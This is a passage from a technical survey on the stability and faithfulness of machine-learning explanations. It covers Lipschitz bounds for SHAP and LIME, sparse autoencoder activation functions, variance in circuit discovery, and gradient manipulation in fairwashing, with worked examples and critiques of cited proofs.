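Conditional values avoid this difference, because the theorem then requires the models to be close only on possible data. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ have mean zero, both models receive the attributions $(0.5, 0.5)$. This protects against someone who alters a model outside the data to hide its reliance on a sensitive feature. Other researchers have demonstrated this attack on LIME and SHAP. But conditional values also give each model a nonzero attribution for a feature that does not appear in its formula.

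### Guarantees for most pairs of inputs

Khan and colleagues replace the global Lipschitz constant with the probabilistic definition given earlier, under which close pairs of inputs satisfy the Lipschitz inequality with probability at least $1-\alpha$. They define the astuteness of an explanation method as the probability that, for two inputs within a distance $r$, the explanations differ by at most $\lambda$ times the distance between the inputs. For SHAP in the 2-norm, they prove that astuteness is at least $1-\beta$ with $\lambda = 2\sqrt d\,L$, where $\beta \ge \alpha$.

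The number $\beta$ has to cover the altered inputs as well as the original ones. The proof also uses the worst subset of features for each pair, so $\beta$ must be the probability that the inequality fails for at least one subset. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, so if the inequality fails for each subset on a different 0.1% of pairs, every pair could have a subset for which it fails.

For methods that remove one feature at a time, Khan and colleagues claim an astuteness of $1-\alpha$ without further assumptions. That claim is false if the altered inputs lie outside the data. Suppose both features are always between 1 and 2, and the model is

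$$f(x) = 100\,x_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_2).$$

The output is 0 on all the data, so the Lipschitz inequality holds for every positive $L$ with $\alpha = 0$. Setting $x_2$ to zero changes the output to $100x_1$, so the attribution of $x_2$ is $-100x_1$, which changes 100 times as fast as $x_1$. Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the model is Lipschitz everywhere.

Khan and colleagues trained the same four-layer network with no limit, a weak limit and a strong limit on its Lipschitz constant. SHAP, RISE and CXPlain (which estimates the effect of removing single features) all reached an astuteness of 1 at a smaller $\lambda$ when the limit was stronger. Across four classifiers and seven data sets, measured astuteness always exceeded the predicted lower bound. The gap, averaged over a range of $\lambda$, varied from 0.003 to 0.76, so the bound was nearly exact in some cases and of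 little use in others. These tests were not very local, since they counted two inputs as close if they were less than the median distance between training points apart.

The bounds do not rank the methods by astuteness, since RISE has the smaller theoretical factor but consistently had the lowest astuteness of the three. In a separate comparison on four benchmark data sets, LIME was more stable than SHAP on all four for a neural network, but less stable on three for logistic regression.

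A Lipschitz guarantee on the model does not cover explanations from the version of LIME that sorts feature values into bins. Khan and colleagues point out that two inputs on opposite sides of a bin's edge can receive completely different explanations, however close the inputs are.

### Adding features without changing the class

Some explanations only list the features that matter. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, describe a vision transformer that classifies a picture as a goldfish. The model still predicts goldfish when only the quarter of the image that SHAP ranks highest is visible, but revealing one more patch changes the prediction to axolotl.

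They call an explanation incrementally stable with radius $r$ if revealing up to $r$ more features never changes the class predicted from the selected ones. It is decrementally stable with radius $r$ if hiding up to $r$ unselected features of the full input never changes the class. Suppose that revealing or hiding one feature changes each class probability by at most $\lambda$. The gap between the two highest probabilities then shrinks by at most $2\lambda$ per feature, so both guarantees hold with radius

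$$r = \frac{\text{probability gap}}{2\lambda}.$$

For incremental stability, the gap comes from the input with only the selected features visible. For decremental stability, it comes from the full input.

Ordinary networks have no useful $\lambda$, so Xue and colleagues construct one by smoothing. They keep each feature with probability $\lambda$, set the others to zero, and average the class probabilities over many such random masks. Revealing one more feature affects the result only for masks that keep it. A mask keeps a given feature with probability $\lambda$, and a class probability can change by at most 1, so the average changes by at most $\lambda$ for any network and activation function.

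This argument holds even if the features are not kept independently. Xue and colleagues use a single random number to decide which features to keep, so only 64 masks can occur. Running the network on all 64 gives the exact average, which randomised smoothing with normal noise cannot do.

The gap is at most 1, so guaranteeing even one feature requires $\lambda \le \tfrac12$. With $\lambda = \tfrac18$ and a gap of 0.6, the radius is 2.4, so the guarantee covers two features. The largest possible radius at this $\lambda$ is 4 features, or about 6% of an image divided into 64 patches. The smoothed model also makes each prediction from about eight patches at a time, so the explanation describes a different model from the original.

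When SHAP selected the top quarter of patches in 2,000 ImageNet images, the guarantees were larger for hiding features than for revealing them, because the full image gives a wider gap. Attacks on 250 images often had to alter about half the patches before the class changed, so the guarantees were conservative. Accuracy fell as $\lambda$ decreased, much more for the convolutional ResNet-50 than for the vision transformer or the language model RoBERTa. SHAP tended to need the fewest selected features and the plain gradient the most, but Xue and colleagues do not consider the difference decisive.

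This guarantee concerns one input and one list of features. It does not rule out a different list for a neighbouring input.

### From the input to the hidden layer

A network's hidden values can change even when its output is stable. In the earlier example $a(x) + a(-x)$ with ReLU, the inputs $-0.1$ and $0.1$ give the same output, but the hidden values are $(0, 0.1)$ for the first input and $(0.1, 0)$ for the second. An explanation that names the active unit should therefore differ between the two inputs.

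Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-Based Explanations*, argue that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does. They propose three measures of instability. Each divides the relative change in the explanation by another change and takes the largest ratio over nearby inputs with the same predicted class. The divisor is the relative change in the input for relative input stability, the relative change in a hidden layer for relative representation stability, and the change in the scores for relative output stability. Despite the names, higher values mean less stability.

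A Lipschitz constant links the first two measures. Let $h(x)$ be the hidden layer and $L_1$ the Lipschitz constant from the input to that layer. If relative change means the length of the difference divided by the length of the original vector, then

$$\text{input measure} \;\le\; L_1\,\frac{\|x\|}{\|h(x)\|}\times\text{representation measure}.$$

The inequality follows from $\|h(x)-h(x')\| \le L_1\|x-x'\|$ after dividing both sides by the norms. Agarwal and colleagues invert the ratio in their final step, writing it as $\|h(x)\|/\|x\|$. They also divide vectors entry by entry, so the norms do not separate as their proof assumes.

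The inverted ratio can make the bound false. For example, a ReLU unit that computes $h = x - 9$ near $x = 10$ has $L_1 = 1$. Moving $x$ from 10 to 10.1 changes the input by 1% and the hidden value by 10%, from 1 to 1.1. If the explanation changes by 5%, the input measure is 5 and the representation measure is 0.5. Multiplying the representation measure by the correct factor of 10 gives a limit of exactly 5, but the printed factor of 0.1 gives a limit of 0.05, which the input measure exceeds.

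Agarwal and colleagues tested the bounds on three data sets, using 100 test points with 50 perturbations each, and found no violations. The bounds were on average 233% above the measured values. When the hidden vector is at least as long as the input, the inverted ratio only makes the bound larger, so such tests can miss the error. Averaging gradients over noise was the most stable of seven explanation methods by the representation and output measures.

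The relevant constant for an explanation of a hidden layer is $L_1$, which depends on the layers before that one. Later layers can suppress a large change in the hidden layer, so a stable output doesn't show that the hidden layer is stable.

### How an autoencoder's activation function can make a reading jump

Researchers often read a language model's hidden state $h$ with a second, much smaller network called a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder turns $h$ into many features, and its decoder reconstructs $h$ from them:

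$$z = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training makes $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. Researchers then label each feature with a concept, usually by looking at the texts that activate it.

The activation function $\phi$ is part of the autoencoder, not the language model, and it adds its own instability. Early sparse autoencoders used ReLU. JumpReLU returns $u$ if $u$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$ and 0 otherwise. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) trains a separate threshold for each feature. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero.

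Suppose a small change in the hidden state moves two features' pre-activation values from $(1.001, 0.999)$ to $(0.999, 1.001)$, a distance of about 0.003.

| Encoder activation | Features before | Features after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1.001, 0.999) | (0.999, 1.001) | 0.003 |
| JumpReLU, $\theta = 1$ | (1.001, 0) | (0, 1.001) | 1.42 |
| TopK, $k = 1$ | (1.001, 0) | (0, 1.001) | 1.42 |

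With JumpReLU and TopK, a small change in the input can make a feature's value jump from zero. Making the change smaller does not reduce the jump, so neither function has a finite Lipschitz constant. A ReLU feature can also switch on after a tiny change, but its value starts near zero. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) includes JumpReLU in its experiments but acknowledges that the function does not meet the Lipschitz and smoothness conditions of the paper's theory.

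Under TopK, a small change in one feature can abruptly switch off another, whereas under JumpReLU with a fixed threshold, each feature depends only on its own value. For example, under TopK, a feature whose value stays at 1 can switch off when another rises from 0.99 to 1.01. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) shows that an autoencoder trained with TopK can use JumpReLU after training, although reconstruction is worse if more features are active than during training.

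The jumps come from how these functions enforce sparsity. *AbsTopK* (2025) shows that all three functions solve the problem of staying close to the original value $u$ while keeping a penalty on active features small. If the penalty is $\lambda z$ for a feature of size $z \ge 0$, the solution is $\max(0, u-\lambda)$, which is ReLU with a bias. If the penalty is a fixed amount $c$ for any nonzero value, the solution keeps $u$ only when $u^2/2 > c$, which gives JumpReLU with threshold $\sqrt{2c}$.

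ReLU is therefore continuous but less accurate. With $\lambda = 1$, it gives 2 for a feature of size 3, while JumpReLU with $\theta = 1$ gives 3. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes JumpReLU and BatchTopK, which applies TopK's limit across a batch of inputs, as the state of the art. The paper converts its BatchTopK autoencoders to JumpReLU after training, so their outputs can still jump.

A guarantee is still available away from the jumps. If a feature's value before JumpReLU is $u$ and its row of encoder weights is $w$, the feature cannot switch on or off while the hidden state moves by less than

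$$\frac{|u-\theta|}{\|w\|}.$$

For $u = 1.5$, $\theta = 1$ and $\|w\| = 1$, this distance is 0.5. Under TopK with rows of length 1, the selected set stays the same if the hidden state moves by less than half the gap between the $k$th and $(k+1)$th largest values. Dividing either distance by $L_1$ gives a distance within which the input can move with the same guarantee. In a transformer, $L_1$ must be a local Lipschitz constant, because standard attention has no global one.

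### Feature readings after one word changes

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested how readings respond to changes in the text. They used JumpReLU autoencoders on two Gemma 2 models and a TopK autoencoder on Llama 3 8B. Another language model wrote 50 versions of each input, replacing one word with a synonym in each. The researchers then measured what share of the most active features stayed among the most active.

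| Model and number of features | Features retained |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 16,000 | 73.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 65,000 | 70.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 | 71.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 | 68.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, 131,000 | 66.2% |

The researchers individually tracked the few strongest and few weakest features. No synonym switched off any of the strongest or switched on any of the weakest, so the changes must have occurred among other features. Within each Gemma model, the larger autoencoder retained a smaller share of its features. The TopK autoencoder retained the smallest share, but it belongs to a different language model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the activation function.

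Li and colleagues instead searched for the most disruptive single-token changes. These altered the readings much more and could switch many individual features on or off. To check whether the language model itself had changed, they trained simple classifiers on its hidden states to detect broad properties, such as whether a news title concerned business. The share of cases these classifiers missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points.

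Li and colleagues conclude that the changes do not substantially alter the model's internal representations. Their test supports a weaker conclusion, because a classifier for one property depends on one direction in the hidden state, and the hidden state can move far in all the others without changing the classifier's output. To separate the autoencoder's instability from the language model's, researchers would need to measure how far the hidden state moved and compare that with the distances at which features switch.

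Their definition of robustness also assumes that the meaning of a text changes in proportion to the number of edited tokens, up to constant factors. This assumption fails when inserting "not" reverses the meaning, or when a paraphrase changes most of the words but preserves the meaning. So a changed reading after one edit is not always an error, which is why the synonym test is easier to interpret.

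Noise can change which features a sparse autoencoder selects even when its reconstruction remains good. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds noise before JumpReLU's threshold. Across seven settings with similar numbers of active features, the overlap between selected sets stayed between 0.71 and 0.72, while the autoencoder reconstructed between 68% and 79% of the hidden state's variance. Selection was therefore not more stable at the settings with better reconstruction.

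### Different seeds, different features

Retraining the autoencoder can produce different features even if the language model and the text stay the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on one feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared across seeds. They found the same effect in three language models and with several kinds of autoencoder.

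Autoencoders with ReLU were more stable across seeds than those with TopK, even at equal sparsity. Ranking the two by continuity gives the same order, but continuity in the hidden state does not determine which features training finds. The two kinds also use different training losses. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up the hidden state, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

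*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that each feature has a similar counterpart in an independently trained autoencoder. The stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones have little individual effect and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text.

Many unstable features still reflect a recurring structure. For example, if a model stores a quantity in a plane within its hidden state, one autoencoder may describe that plane with directions at 0 and 90 degrees, and another with directions at 45 and 135 degrees. None of the first autoencoder's features match the second's, but both pairs span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduce this effect in a synthetic model, where the subspace is recoverable but the individual features are not.

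*SALVE* (2025) finds similar agreement in the effects of interventions. Ten autoencoders trained with different seeds learned different features of the same classifier. When the researchers used these features to suppress classes, accuracy fell along nearly identical curves, and the same classes were hardest to suppress. A claim about such an effect can therefore be stable even when the names of the features change.

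### Circuits from resampled data

To find a circuit, researchers usually measure how much each connection, or edge, in the network matters. They run the model on an input, replace the value that one edge carries with its value on a corrupted version of that input, and record the change in the output. They average these changes over many inputs to score each edge, then use a selection rule to keep the edges that matter most.

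Measuring every edge's effect exactly takes too long in a large model, so edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates it by multiplying the change in the edge's value by the gradient. This estimate can be wrong when the change crosses a kink in the activation function. Suppose replacing the edge's value moves a ReLU unit's weighted sum from $-1$ to $1$. The unit's output rises by 1, but the gradient at $-1$ is 0, so EAP estimates no effect. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over points between the original and replacement values. The average here is ½, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives the correct effect of 1.

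Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much edge scores vary between inputs. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation was often about half the mean for exact scores, and often larger than the mean for scores approximated with edge attribution patching (EAP). The approximation therefore adds noise to effects that already vary between inputs.

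They then ran the procedure repeatedly on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, using three language tasks, including subject-verb agreement. The table shows the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Change to the data | Jaccard index | Circuit error |
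|---|---|---|
| 100 random resamples | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New data sets of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Resampling draws examples with replacement, so each resample leaves out about 37% of the originals. This may partly explain why resampling produced less agreement than new data. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. The average here is below that threshold.

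The choice of method mattered even more. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, on a task that requires a later year than the one in the prompt, two settings of EAP-IG gave circuits of 28 and 10 edges. The circuits shared only three edges, for a Jaccard index of 0.086. Because they differed in size, the index could have been at most 0.36, even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one. Their errors were almost the same, 0.19 and 0.20, so neither the data nor the error rate could show which circuit was correct.

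On the other two tasks, every setting produced a circuit that disagreed with this model on at least 69% of inputs. Comparing the edges of such circuits gives little evidence about the mechanism, because the circuits do not reproduce the model's behaviour.

Some of the instability comes from the discovery method and the mixture of prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) tested the CEAP method on two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models. For each task, it compared the circuits found from four subsets of 1,000 examples, drawn from about 10,000. CEAP's circuits agreed with each other more than EAP-IG's did and were about as faithful. The paper also found that different prompt templates activate different circuits, so pooling templates averages over several mechanisms, and the result depends on how many examples of each template the sample contains.

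### Circuits with guarantees

Measured agreement covers only the data sets tested. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) instead prove that a circuit stays the same under edits to the data set that defines a concept, such as a set of crocodile pictures. They report that their circuits have up to 56% higher accuracy than baseline circuits, use up to 80% fewer components, and perform better on images from other distributions.

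*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verification to certify what a circuit does across whole regions of inputs and all replacement values within a stated range for the components outside the circuit. It also guarantees several forms of minimality, meaning that the circuit contains no unnecessary components. It does not certify that the same circuit will emerge from other data.

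The small network from the beginning shows what such a guarantee involves. At the input $(2,1)$ it predicts the first class. If the circuit is only the path through the first hidden unit, and we replace the second unit's value with a number $p$, the scores become $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $p$.

For every input within a distance of 0.5, $x_1 + x_2$ is at least 2.29, so the first score is at least 4.59. The second unit's actual value is at most 1.71 in this region. The circuit therefore predicts the first class for every input in the region and every replacement value the unit could take there. The full network also predicts the first class for all these inputs, so the circuit preserves its decision throughout the region. Sampling inputs and replacement values could support this conclusion but not prove it.

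## Judging the argument that a trusted explanation needs a stable output

Gradients, removal-based attributions, feature readings and circuits each need a different kind of stability. The claim that a person should trust an explanation only if the output it explains is stable covers only one of these. Writing out the premises shows where the claim holds and fails.

### The premises and who holds them

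1. A person who reads an explanation of one prediction uses it to anticipate what the model will do in similar cases.
2. The explanation can serve that purpose only if it would be nearly the same in those cases.
3. If the output changes abruptly between two similar cases, a correct explanation must change abruptly too.
4. An explanation that cannot serve that purpose does not deserve trust.

So nobody should trust an explanation of an unstable output. Anyone who infers that saliency maps are reliable because the Lipschitz constant is small also needs the converse, that a stable output guarantees a stable explanation.

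Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola defend premises 1 and 2, but they require the explanation to be stable, not the output. Chen, Guo and colleagues, in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, likewise hold that explanations must be faithful and stable to foster trust, and they measure whether the most important features stay the same. Agarwal and colleagues accept premise 3 but reject premise 2, because they want an explanation to change wherever the model's behaviour does. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, come closest to the converse. They prove that a model's robustness determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model gives robust explanations. Khan and colleagues prove a version of the converse that holds for removal-based attributions on most pairs of inputs.

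How well the argument holds depends on what trusting an explanation means. Trust can mean believing that the explanation is correct about one prediction, that it predicts the output at nearby inputs, or that it applies to other cases and later versions of the model.

### The 2018 criterion and its experiments

For an explanation $e(x)$, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\frac{\|e(x)-e(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.1.$$

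A search algorithm looks for the worst $x'$ using up to 200 evaluations, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer to compute. The result is a lower bound on the true maximum. For categorical data, where small continuous changes mean little, the comparison includes only actual test cases within $\varepsilon$ of each other.

They describe the ratio as unitless and use it to compare methods. But halving every attribution halves the ratio without making the method more informative, so the comparison is fair only if the methods' attributions share a scale.

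They tested seven explanation methods on a convolutional network using the MNIST digits. Small random noise hardly changed the predicted probability, but it changed the explanations considerably, especially those from LIME and from occlusion, which covers parts of the image. For one photograph of a dog, they found a nearly identical image with a very different saliency map, although the probability of the predicted class moved only from 0.7308 to 0.7307. They conclude that methods that alter the input tend to be less stable than gradient methods.

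This ranking seems to conflict with Lin and colleagues' theorem that removal-based attributions are stable whenever the output is. But the theorem applies to exact values, and LIME and SHAP usually estimate theirs from random samples. If sampling alone makes two runs differ by 0.01 and the inputs are 0.001 apart, the ratio is already 10.

Another experiment used random forests, which average many decision trees. A forest's output is constant within box-shaped regions of the input space and jumps at their edges. LIME or SHAP values that change abruptly at those edges may describe the model correctly, so a high ratio does not by itself mean the explanation is faulty.

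### Explaining one prediction correctly

Suppose a lender approves a loan exactly when the applicant's income is at least 30,000. The output jumps from 0 to 1 at that income, so its Lipschitz constant is infinite. Yet the rule completely explains both the approval of an applicant who earns 30,001 and the refusal of one who earns 29,999.

Premise 3 is false in general, because the same rule is correct on both sides of the jump. The premise can hold for explanations that give each input a number, but that depends on the method. With a reference income of zero, a removal-based attribution jumps from 0 at an income of 29,999 to 1 at 30,001. The gradient is 0 at both incomes, which is correct and stable but doesn't show where the threshold is.

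Deep networks also do not need stable outputs for an explanation of one prediction to be correct. Around most inputs, a ReLU network is exactly linear, so its gradient and an intercept describe it there without error, however large its Lipschitz constant.

### Predicting the output at nearby inputs

A gradient $\nabla f(x)$ predicts that moving the input by $\delta$ changes the score by $\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta$. The error of this prediction is

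$$f(x+\delta)-f(x)-\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta=\int_0^1\big(\nabla f(x+t\delta)-\nabla f(x)\big)\cdot\delta\,dt.$$

If the curvature is at most $K$ along the way, the gradient has changed by at most $Kt\|\delta\|$ after a fraction $t$ of the path. The error is therefore at most

$$\int_0^1 Kt\,\|\delta\|^2\,dt=\tfrac12K\|\delta\|^2.$$

The Lipschitz constant $L$ does not appear in this bound. For the steep function $1000x$, $K = 0$, so the gradient predicts every output exactly.

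By contrast, $0.01\sin(100x)$ is smooth, has $L = 1$ and stays between $-0.01$ and $0.01$. But its curvature reaches 100, and its gradient swings from 1 to $-1$ over a distance of 0.031. The gradient at $x = 0$ predicts an output of 0.03 at $x = 0.03$, but the actual output is 0.0014. The gradient also predicted poorly in the softplus example, where the output was stable but bent sharply. A stable output is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for a gradient to predict well.

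A small Lipschitz constant $L$ does help someone who ignores the explanation. If they predict that the output stays the same when the input changes by $\delta$, their error is at most $L\|\delta\|$. A prediction made with the gradient has a smaller error bound only when $\|\delta\|$ is below $2L/K$. That limit is 0.02 for the sine function, and there is no limit for $1000x$.

Two papers from 2026 define faithfulness in terms of prediction. One of them, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applies the idea to the explanations that language models give of their own answers. An observer predicts the model's answer to a related question, first without the explanation and then with it. A faithful explanation should make those predictions more accurate. If the model answers nearly every related question the same way, the observer already predicts well without the explanation, so the explanation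 can improve accuracy only a little.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The attribution must predict the effects of a stated set of interventions within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have covered the altered inputs that those interventions produce. Neither condition limits how sharply the model's output may change with its input.

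### Applying an explanation to other cases and later models

The argument is more convincing when people need a short explanation that they can reuse. Suppose a diagnostic model changes its answer whenever the scanner adds a little noise. An engineer could trace each answer exactly, but a clinician would learn nothing about the next patient from one trace. If the output flips under changes that everyone considers irrelevant, the model has no regular behaviour for a short explanation to describe.

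This defence supports a narrower requirement than a small Lipschitz constant, namely that irrelevant perturbations should not change the decision in the cases to which people apply the explanation. A margin certificate can establish this for perturbations below a given size. Steepness in a relevant direction does no harm, as $1000x$ shows.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask what an explanation should show if the model is unstable. In their example, an image classifier relies on the object in every picture but on background noise only in some. They doubt there is a general answer. For debugging, they think the explanation should probably include the noise. For learning about the phenomenon the model predicts, they want only the stable influences, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model. Readers then need to know that the explanation leaves out something that affected the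 prediction.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that stability can lead to faithfulness, because without it several incompatible interpretations may fit the same behaviour, whereas robust interpretations should share common themes. But agreement between methods is evidence of faithfulness only if the methods would have disagreed if they were wrong. For example, two methods that always highlight the centre of an image are stable and agree with each other, whatever the network computes.

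### Equal predictions with different gradients

People also reuse explanations after an engineer retrains the model. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that two models can make the same predictions but have dissimilar gradients. For any two-class model whose label is the sign of a score, and any bounded, continuous, piecewise differentiable function $g$, there is another model that gives the same label at every input but has the gradient of $g$ everywhere except close to the decision boundary.

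The proof shifts $g$ up by a constant where the label is positive and down where it is negative, which leaves its gradient unchanged. In a strip near the boundary, the new score has to rise from one shifted copy to the other. The slope gets steeper as the strip narrows, so the theorem does not cover models with a fixed Lipschitz constant.

A Lipschitz limit does not remove the problem, though. Compare

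$$h_1(x)=\tfrac12x \qquad\text{and}\qquad h_2(x)=\tfrac12x+0.005\sin(100x).$$

The functions $h_1$ and $h_2$ both have slopes between 0 and 1 and change sign only at $x = 0$, so they give the same labels everywhere. Their scores never differ by more than 0.005. But the gradient of $h_1$ is always 0.5, while the gradient of $h_2$ varies between 0 and 1.

Black and colleagues also trained hundreds of networks per data set and compared their saliency maps. The table covers networks that differ only in their random seed. The second column gives the share of test inputs on which at least two of 24 networks predicted different classes. The other columns give the average overlap between one map's five most important features and another's.

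| Data set | Inputs with any disagreement | Overlap: same input, two networks | Overlap: two inputs, one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 57.0% | 27% | 20% |
| Seizure | 6.0% | 12% | 14% |
| Warfarin dosing | 9.8% | 67% | 37% |
| Taiwanese Credit | 8.2% | 76% | 55% |
| Adult income | 8.7% | 83% | 46% |

The German Credit result is hard to interpret because the networks often disagreed about the prediction as well. The seizure data give clearer evidence because the networks almost always agreed on the class. Even so, different networks' maps for the same input overlapped no more than a single network's maps for unrelated inputs. On the other three data sets, most of the important features remained important after retraining.

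Averaging the maps of several networks roughly doubled the agreement on the main measures, but the average describes the group rather than any single network in it. Black and colleagues also let the group abstain when its vote was not statistically clear. With ten or more networks per group, no two groups predicted different classes for any test input. On the seizure data, groups of ten abstained on 2.6% of inputs.

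### Hiding a feature from the explanation

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, keep the scores equal as well as the labels. They assume that the data lie on a surface whose dimension, $d$, is much smaller than the dimension of the input space, $D$. Training fixes the model's behaviour along the surface but not perpendicular to it. They prove that another model can have identical scores on all the data while its gradient matches almost any chosen target. After rescaling, the mean squared difference between the gradient and the target is at most $d/D$.

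In their example, a bank scores applicants with the weights 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income. The gradient $(0.9, 0.1)$ exposes the discrimination. The bank then adds taxes paid as a third feature, which always equals 0.4 times income. Because $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes}$ is zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any result. The gradient becomes

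$$(0.9,\ 400.1,\ -1000),$$

in which gender looks negligible.

Output stability would help here. The manipulation raises the score's Lipschitz constant from 0.91 to about 1,077. Since the scores on the data stay the same, the certified distance to the decision boundary shrinks by a factor of about 1,200. But the bank could bring the constant back down to about 1 by dividing all scores by 1,077, so readers couldn't detect the change from the Lipschitz constant without also seeing the margins.

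Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along the data. In the example, this gives $(0.9, 0.086, 0.034)$ for both models, so the manipulation no longer works. For images, the method first has to estimate the surface the data lie on.

These results show that equal predictions do not guarantee equal explanations. Each gradient still correctly describes its own model. However, someone who cares only about real applicants has little use for the effect of changing taxes while income stays fixed. The training condition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* would exclude that intervention unless the model had trained on such cases.

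### What forced stability costs

An explanation method can be stable even if the model's gradient is not, but only by departing from that gradient. Suppose the true gradients at two inputs a distance $d$ apart differ by $\Delta$, and the explanation may change by at most $\lambda d$ between them. By the triangle inequality, the errors at the two inputs add up to at least $\Delta-\lambda d$, so at one of them the error is at least

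$$\tfrac12(\Delta-\lambda d).$$

For $|x|$, the gradient changes by $\Delta = 2$ between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, a distance of $d = 0.2$. Any explanation with $\lambda = 1$ is therefore wrong by at least 0.9 at one of these inputs. If the gradient already changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance, this lower limit on the error disappears, and an explanation can be stable without losing accuracy.

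Tan and Tian distinguish the same two cases. They prove that combining a non-robust model with a smoothing kernel gives strictly more robust explanations, but argue that these may be less faithful. They prove the tradeoff for averaged gradients and report supporting experiments with six explanation methods. For plain gradients, a model counts as "robust" only if it has low curvature.

Engineers can instead smooth the model itself. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) compared convolutional networks trained with ReLU to ones trained with softplus of sharpness 0.9. They measured how grainy each saliency map was and treated the change in graininess caused by an explanation method as a sign of lost faithfulness.

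In their units, the plain gradient had a graininess of 0.390 for ReLU and 0.202 for softplus. Averaging the gradients over noise lowered the ReLU value only to 0.286 and changed the softplus value by just 0.005. The softplus network's plain gradient was therefore smoother than even the averaged ReLU gradient.

This is evidence for choosing a smooth activation function before training, but the measure captures graininess within one map rather than stability between inputs. It also ignores shifts, so a method that moved the whole map onto the wrong object would show no loss of faithfulness. On ImageNet, a vision transformer with GELU showed smaller changes than a ResNet-50, which Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute more to the transformer architecture than to GELU.

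Stability alone is an even worse goal for an explanation method. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues describe the explanation with the lowest sensitivity as vacuous. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that catches such explanations by randomising the network's weights and checking whether the explanation changes.

The weight-randomisation test is compatible with requiring stability. As Anders and colleagues point out, randomising the weights changes the network's output dramatically. A faithful explanation should then change too, and should change little when the relevant behaviour of the network changes little. Ye and Farnia likewise treat the test as independent of stability under retraining, which does not change the relation between inputs and labels. An explanation that passes the test depends on the weights, but may still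 be incorrect.

### Requirements that conflict

Attribution methods disagree even when the model and input are fixed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also cite a result by Bilodeau and colleagues that, by their summary, shows no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

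One conflict of this kind can arise with just a single input. In many methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, the attributions must add up to the change in output from a reference input. A user may also expect a positive attribution to mean that raising the input raises the output. Let the reference be 0, and compare these functions at $x = 1$.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution at 1 | Output at 1.1 |
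|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| $3x-2x^2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |

The attribution must be 1 for both functions, yet one output rises and the other falls. Dividing both functions by 3 gives each a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 on this range, and the conflict remains. A more stable model therefore does not make every attribution method suitable for every use.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution depends on assumptions, such as the choice of reference, and that researchers should report them. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) adds that a faithfulness test needs a justification from outside the mathematics, based on what the explanation is about, what rules require it to disclose, and what purpose the disclosure serves. The paper's case study is a Wells Fargo procedure for telling people why the bank decided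 against them. A refused applicant who wants to know what to change needs an explanation that predicts the next decision, but an auditor checking one past refusal does not.

### Which stability each explanation needs

| Explanation and its use | Stability it needs | Is a small Lipschitz constant of the output enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rule or trace of one prediction | None | Not needed |
| Plain gradient, for tiny changes at one input | None, if the gradient exists there | Not needed |
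| Plain gradient, for predicting nearby outputs | Low curvature over the distance of use | No |
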